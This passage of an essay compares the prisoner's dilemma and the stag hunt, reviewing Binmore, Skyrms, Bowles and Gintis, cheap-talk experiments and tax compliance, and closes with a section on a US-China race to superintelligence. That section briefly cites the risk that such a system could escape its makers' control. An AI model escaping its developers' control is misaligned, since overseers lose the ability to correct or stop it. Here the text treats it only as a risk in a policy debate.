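At δ = 0.95, all four are equilibria. If Alice insists on the second arrangement and Bob on the first, each will punish the other, and they will end up in the fourth although both wanted to cooperate. Trusting that the other player is willing to cooperate would not prevent this, because they disagree about the terms. Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems.

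A reader who reviewed the post tested this on five of Wikipedia's examples of the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer judged the pub game a better model of climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War arms race, in which the parties can talk and have to agree on terms. Advertising by rival companies remained a prisoner's dilemma, largely because the law generally forbids collusion. Doping in sport was less clear, because an athlete deciding whether to take drugs faces a prisoner's dilemma with an authority that punishes defection, but the negotiations over that authority's rules resemble the pub game. The reviewer counted doping in Demski's favour, for a score of four out of five. This is one reader's judgement, and doping would count against Demski if the question were only about the athlete's choice.

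### A known last round

Another reviewer of Demski's post objected that people die, so any game between them has a maximum length. This matters because the folk theorem fails if there is a known last round. Both players will defect in that round, since nothing follows it. Their behavior in the round before then can't affect what comes next, so they will defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

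Skyrms reviews three replies and finds two of them already in Nash's comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. One is that cooperation can be nearly an equilibrium. Against Trigger in a game of 100 rounds, the best response is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. With the payoffs above, this earns only 1 more than cooperating throughout, or 0.01 per round, and players may not care about such a small gain.

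Another reply is that people can't reason that far back. Nash thought this was true of 100 rounds, and expected cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". Abraham Neyman made the idea precise in 1985 by modelling the players as simple machines. If the game is long compared with the size of the machines, they cannot count to the last round, and tit for tat can be an equilibrium.

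The third reply, from David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson in 1982, is that players may be unsure about each other. If I think my partner might be someone who always returns cooperation, I may do best to cooperate until near the end, even if I am entirely selfish. In Flood and Dresher's experiment, both players cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds and both defected in only 14, which fits all three replies.

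Skyrms thinks the choice of reply matters for Binmore's theory. If cooperation depends on limited reasoning, a social contract is still a choice among equilibria, much as Binmore describes it. If cooperation depends on people ignoring small gains, they will differ in how much they ignore, and a contract that asks them to ignore too much will be unstable. If it depends on what people believe about one another, choosing a social contract resembles choosing an ideology.

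### Mistakes and hidden defections

The basic folk theorem also assumes that players can see what the others do. Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Cooperation*, argue that this makes it a poor guide to large groups. In a repeated public goods game, members can punish a free rider only by withholding their own contributions, which also hurts everyone else. The larger the group, the more often someone fails to contribute by mistake. If each member does so 5 percent of the time, there will be at least one apparent defection in about 10 percent of rounds in a pair and about 64 percent in a group of 20. Bowles and Gintis simulated groups in which each contribution produced a benefit twice as large as what the contributor gave up, and members made mistakes 4 percent of the time. Even when members were very patient, fewer than half contributed in groups of four, and fewer than 20 percent in groups of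 six.

Theorists have proved folk theorems for games with noisy information, but in the best-known model the gains from cooperation shrink exponentially as the group grows, unless the players also become more patient. That model still assumes that everyone receives the same information. Compte and Postlewaite (2007) write in *Repeated Relationships with Limits on Information Processing* that even slight departures from this assumption make coordination dramatically harder.

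Bowles and Gintis also object that the folk theorem proves the existence of cooperative equilibria without explaining how anyone finds them. Binmore's answer is fairness norms. Bowles and Gintis agree that groups have shared rules, but doubt that strict ones would survive. They argue that a group that overlooks one defection loses less cooperation to punishment than a group that overlooks none, so other groups copy it. A group that overlooks two then does better still, and the others copy that group instead.

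Seabright presents Binmore with a dilemma about the hunter-gatherers among whom fairness is supposed to have evolved. If they watched each other closely enough to deter all cheating, they met often enough to bargain directly and had no need for fairness. If they didn't watch each other that closely, selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone, for instance by eating some of the honey they found and hiding the rest.

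Binmore (2006) replied in *Why do people cooperate?* that fairness evolved before language was advanced enough for negotiation. He also thought monitoring was easy in a small community, and recalled that his own neighbours in a village had enjoyed keeping track of his comings and goings. This is a reasonable answer for a village, but it doesn't explain cooperation among strangers or in large groups, where Bowles and Gintis's objection is strongest.

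### Habit or preference

Bowles, Gintis and Seabright think people cooperate partly because many are strong reciprocators, who return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off overall. Experiments seem to support this view. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, though they would earn more by defecting.

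Binmore explains this as habit. He thinks people bring into the laboratory norms that suit the repeated games of ordinary life. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger found evidence of this when she ran a public goods game with the Orma, an East African people. Her assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the collections that villages hold for projects such as schools. Villagers enforce contributions to a real harambee, and the Orma gave generously in the game even though it had no penalty for free riding.

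If cooperation in one-shot games is a habit, it should fade as players learn that nobody can retaliate. Binmore reports that John Ledyard and David Sally independently surveyed the many public goods experiments and both found that 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing. Nearly all of Dal Bó and Fréchette's students also stopped cooperating where defection was the only equilibrium.

But generosity doesn't always fade. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People still reject low offers after ten or so trials, by which time most players of the prisoner's dilemma have learned to defect. Binmore replies that every division is a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, so players who arrive with a norm of fair division have little reason to abandon it.

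Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's public goods experiment is harder for Binmore to explain. Contributions fell almost to nothing in ten rounds, but when players could pay to fine free riders, they learned to cooperate. A purely selfish player would not pay to punish someone they will never meet again. Binmore answers that a little anger at free riders is enough. In a model by Jakub Steiner, players punish only the worst free rider and share the cost, so each pays very little, but every player still has a reason to avoid being the worst.

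Binmore makes a similar concession about an experiment in which workers rewarded generous employers with extra effort. He points out that workers made the least possible effort in 16 of the 26 final rounds in which they could have returned an employer's generosity. He then gives a model with eight employers and nine workers, in which each has a one-in-eight chance of being a committed reciprocator and the rest are selfish. In this model, everyone can cooperate until the last round because the selfish players gain by imitating the reciprocators.

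Like Seabright, Binmore argues that a few real reciprocators can give selfish people a reason to cooperate. But Seabright thinks these reciprocators exist because humans evolved a preference for reciprocating, while Binmore thinks they have simply absorbed the norms of everyday life more deeply than other people.

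## Enforcement or trust: telling the games apart and choosing a remedy

Anyone who wants more cooperation in a village, a market or a treaty needs to know which game people are playing. The test is whether people would still defect if they were sure that the others would cooperate. They would in the prisoner's dilemma, because T is greater than R, but not in the stag hunt.

Defection doesn't show which game people are playing, because P is greater than S in both, so anyone who expects the other player to defect does best to defect too. Stag hunters who no longer trust one another therefore behave exactly like players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in a one-shot game is more informative, because a player who understands the game and still cooperates cannot have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, cooperation is ambiguous too, since the player may cooperate only for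 fear of retaliation.

Assuring people that others will cooperate helps only if they would then cooperate too. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who thinks the other is 70 percent likely to hunt stag will hunt hare, but will switch to stag once assured that the other will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player given the same assurance still defects, and the expected payoff from defecting rises from 3.4 to 4.

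This suggests using penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust and information in a stag hunt. But in many stag hunts, people can't create trust just by talking.

### Why a promise may tell the other player nothing

Binmore explains why with his own version of the stag hunt.

| Binmore's stag hunt: Adam's payoff | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 4 (R) | 0 (S) |
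| **Adam defects** | 3 (T) | 2 (P) |

Suppose that Adam and Eve are used to defecting, and Adam now promises to cooperate and urges Eve to do the same. If he means it, persuading her gets him 4 instead of 0. If he secretly plans to defect, persuading her still gets him 3 instead of 2. He would make the same promise either way, so Eve learns nothing from it. Adam may plan to defect only because he doubts that Eve will believe him, and still try to persuade her. Binmore thinks trusting people is irrational only when there is no good reason to trust them.

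The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990, and it depends on T being greater than P. In Skyrms's version, both are 3, so if Adam plans to hunt hare, he gains nothing by luring Eve into hunting stag. He would then have no reason to lie, and Eve could take his promise as some evidence of what he will do.

Another economist, Joseph Farrell, replied that it matters whether Adam chooses his move before or after he speaks. If he has already decided to defect, Eve can't rely on his promise. But if he speaks first and thinks that Eve believes him, his best move is to keep his word, because he gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. Farrell's argument doesn't settle whether real players would believe the promise.

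### Promises in the laboratory

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played one version of the stag hunt for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half of the sessions, both players first announced their intended moves, but the announcements were not binding.

| Payoffs (R, T, P, S) | Critical belief | Both cooperated, without announcements | Both cooperated, with announcements |
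|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 800, 800, 0 (T = P) | 0.80 | 2% | 70% |
| 1000, 900, 700, 0 (T > P) | 0.875 | 5.5% | 18.5% |

More than 80 percent of announcements in each game were promises to cooperate. When both players promised, 96 percent kept their word in the game where T equals P, but only about half did in the game where T exceeds P. In the second game, announcements also raised the share of rounds in which only one player cooperated from 27 to 47 percent. That game's slightly higher critical belief may explain part of the difference, but players behaved much the same in both games when they couldn't make announcements.

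Clark and colleagues then tried a version in which defectors do better if their partner defects too (T = 700, P = 900), so nobody has a reason to lie. Yet about half the time, players announced that they would defect, and most pairs ended up defecting. Honest talk doesn't help much when people use it to agree on the worse equilibrium, and these players may have done so because they thought the extra 100 points for mutual cooperation weren't worth the risk.

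*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports a very different result from Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a written message saying which move they intended to make. R was 90, T was 80 and P was 70, so Aumann's argument applied. Both players cooperated in 86 percent of rounds with a message and 16 percent without. Lowering S from 50 to 0, which raises the critical belief from 2/3 to 7/8, made little difference to how well messages worked. They worked almost as well, at 84 percent, when Charness used the Manchester payoffs with T greater than P.

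Nobody has settled why the two experiments disagree. Charness suggests that a message from one player may be easier to interpret than two at once, that people may believe paper more than a computer screen, or that the Barcelona students expected more of one another. An earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues complicates the first suggestion. In a game with T equal to P, both players cooperated 53 percent of the time when one of them could send a message, and 90 percent of the time when both could.

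Charness also tested Farrell's reply by making senders choose their move before writing the message. Mutual cooperation fell to 38 percent, so the order mattered, much as Farrell had suggested. Some groups still cooperated almost always, and others hardly ever did.

A final group in Barcelona played a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 120 and S at 10. Senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but kept only 12 percent of those promises, and both players cooperated in 2 percent of rounds. The kind of message that had worked well in the stag hunt had almost no effect once people could gain by cheating a cooperator. Talk can work better face to face. Charness cites an experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which conversation in person substantially raised contributions in a social dilemma, perhaps because people dislike breaking their word to someone they have met.

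People can also judge others by their past actions. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* describes an experiment with three simple games in which some players exchanged messages and others saw what their opponent had done in the previous round. Both kinds of information increased cooperation and earnings compared with no information, though neither worked perfectly.

### Larger groups

Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. Skyrms's explanation is that the problem of trust multiplies when everyone has to take part. Suppose a hunt fails if even one hunter deserts, and each of the others stays with probability p, independently. In a group of n, the chance that all the others stay is p to the power n − 1. With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 3/4. A hunter must therefore be about 97 percent sure of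 each of the others in a group of ten, and about 99.97 percent sure in a group of a thousand.

Laboratory evidence supports Hume. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, small groups with fixed membership settled on the best equilibrium, while large groups failed to coordinate. A large group can therefore fail without anyone free riding. In this stag hunt, unlike in a public goods game, the best outcome requires everyone to contribute, and nobody in a large group can be confident enough that everyone else will.

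### Choosing whom to deal with

When a model pairs people at random, they can't avoid partners who have let them down. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle added this choice to the stag hunt. In their model, a small group of stag hunters and hare hunters at first meet at random, but the more someone earns from a meeting, the more likely they are to seek out the same partner again. A stag hunter earns 4 with another stag hunter and nothing with a hare hunter, so stag hunters learn to find one another. Hare hunters also end up together, although they earn 3 with anybody.

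Once the stag hunters have found one another, they earn more than the hare hunters. Skyrms and Pemantle then let people occasionally copy whoever was doing best. If people learn whom to meet much faster than they change strategy, stag hunting gradually spreads to the whole group. If they keep meeting at random, the group will most likely end up hunting hare. Between these extremes, either outcome is possible, and luck in the early meetings helps determine which. If people respond to their last partner's move instead of copying the most successful person, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

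Partner choice therefore lets people build trust through experience, without having to believe a promise. It is harder to rely on in a prisoner's dilemma, because a defector earns 4 from a cooperator but only 2 from another defector, and so has an incentive to pursue cooperators. Cooperators need to be able to refuse defectors, which is already a form of punishment.

### Taxes under both diagnoses

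Tax compliance looks like a prisoner's dilemma if each taxpayer would rather evade no matter what others do. Suppose someone owes $1,000 and auditors catch one evader in twenty. A purely selfish taxpayer will pay only if the fine on top of the tax is at least $19,000, since a one-in-twenty chance of losing $20,000 costs $1,000 on average. The remedy is more audits or larger fines.

Binmore takes roughly this view. He follows Hobbes and Hume in assuming that a few knaves will eventually exploit any loophole and that others will learn from them. He expects that if the IRS, the US tax authority, stopped auditing returns, there would soon be too little money for public services. The public goods experiments in which nine-tenths of players end up contributing nothing support his view.

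*The Logic of Reciprocity* (Kahan 2003) argues that many people will pay their share if they believe that others do. On this view, taxpayers are closer to stag hunters, and conspicuous penalties can do harm by suggesting that cheating is common. Research on shared resources offers some support. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns 2018) summarizes findings that many people start out as "conditional cooperators", willing to cooperate if others do.

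Binmore's own example also fits Kahan's view. A survey found that the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on taxes had risen from 11 to 17 percent in five years. The head of the IRS explained that law-abiding people see others cheating and "over time, they feel like chumps". Binmore takes this to show how cheating spreads, but people who feel like chumps only because others cheat might be content to pay if the others paid.

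A penalty could backfire if it convinced people that cheating was common. For example, a taxpayer might owe $1,000 and feel guilty about cheating people who pay, but not about cheating people who cheat. The guilt would be as bad as losing $1,500 if everyone else paid, and proportionally less bad if fewer did. This taxpayer will pay if they believe that at least two-thirds of others do. They believe that 70 percent do, so they pay. A crackdown then adds an expected penalty of $100, which lowers the threshold to 60 percent. But if news of the crackdown convinces the taxpayer that only 55 percent of others pay, they will start to cheat. An expected penalty of $1,000 could not backfire in this way, because it would make paying worthwhile whatever others did.

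The evidence here doesn't show which view is right. The survey measured opinions rather than tax payments, and players in public goods games know that nobody will audit them. Even a collapse in payments after audits ended would fit both views, since conditional cooperators would stop paying once they saw others cheat. A better test would leave audits unchanged and give taxpayers convincing evidence that nearly everyone pays. Selfish taxpayers would ignore it, while conditional cooperators would pay more.

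### A race to superintelligence

The same disagreement arises over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build it would be a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Advocates of racing assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a powerful technology could provoke a rival to attack before it was finished, escape its makers' control, or give a few people unchecked power at home. Each state should therefore prefer to hold back if the other does, and they think that even imperfect verification could give enough assurance, though how much is enough depends on the payoffs. Their payoff table implies that a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1/9 chance that its rival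 will too, provided that the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff, as their argument requires. But they also imagine a state that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and considers that as bad as a rival building one. That state would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that its rival would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible cases. If states fear a rival's victory more than they fear losing control, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also opposes racing, but doubts that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless project. Its authors expect better algorithms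 eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would make a ban harder to verify.

### Where the remedies overlap

Enforcement can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the norm against cheating a cooperator did. Bruns points out that people then still need assurance that others will cooperate, and that the next step is to raise S, the payoff for cooperating alone, above P, the payoff when both defect.

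A refund for people who cooperate alone can remove the fear of doing so. In Skyrms's hunt, suppose the village promises a hare to anyone who hunts stag alone. S rises from 0 to 3, so hunting stag never yields less than hunting hare, and the critical belief falls to zero. If both hunters rely on the promise, the village never has to provide the hare. The same refund fails in the prisoner's dilemma because, even if S rises from 1 to 3, the best reply to a cooperator is still to defect and get 4. Only a lower T or a higher R removes the temptation to defect.

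Repeated dilemmas often need both enforcement and trust. In Skyrms's repeated game, a player who thinks the other equally likely to play Trigger or Always Defect should cooperate only if δ is at least 2/3. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, found that communication makes players more confident but not certain, and suggests a belief of about 0.9 that the other will play Trigger. The required δ then falls to about 0.53, but even certainty would lower it only to 1/2. Andres cites another experiment in which the benefit of communication faded once defection was the only equilibrium. In that case, people need a penalty or a longer relationship before talking can help.

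Most populations probably include both people who would defect whatever others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and people who would cooperate if they were confident that others would, as in a stag hunt. Suppose that 30 percent of hunters are the first kind and 70 percent are the second, and that the second kind hunt stag only if they think a partner is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. If they know the makeup of the population, everyone will hunt hare. If a penalty then makes a third of the deserters stay, a random partner is 80 percent likely to cooperate, so the willing hunters have enough reason to trust their partners and hunt stag, even though the penalty changed the incentives of only 10 percent of hunters.

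Verification also serves both purposes. An authority can't punish defectors unless it can detect them, and a stag hunter wants evidence that the others are at their posts. But verification can create risks. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also expose secrets that help its rival attack it. A state may therefore choose an arms race even if it would gladly limit its weapons once it was sure that its rival had.
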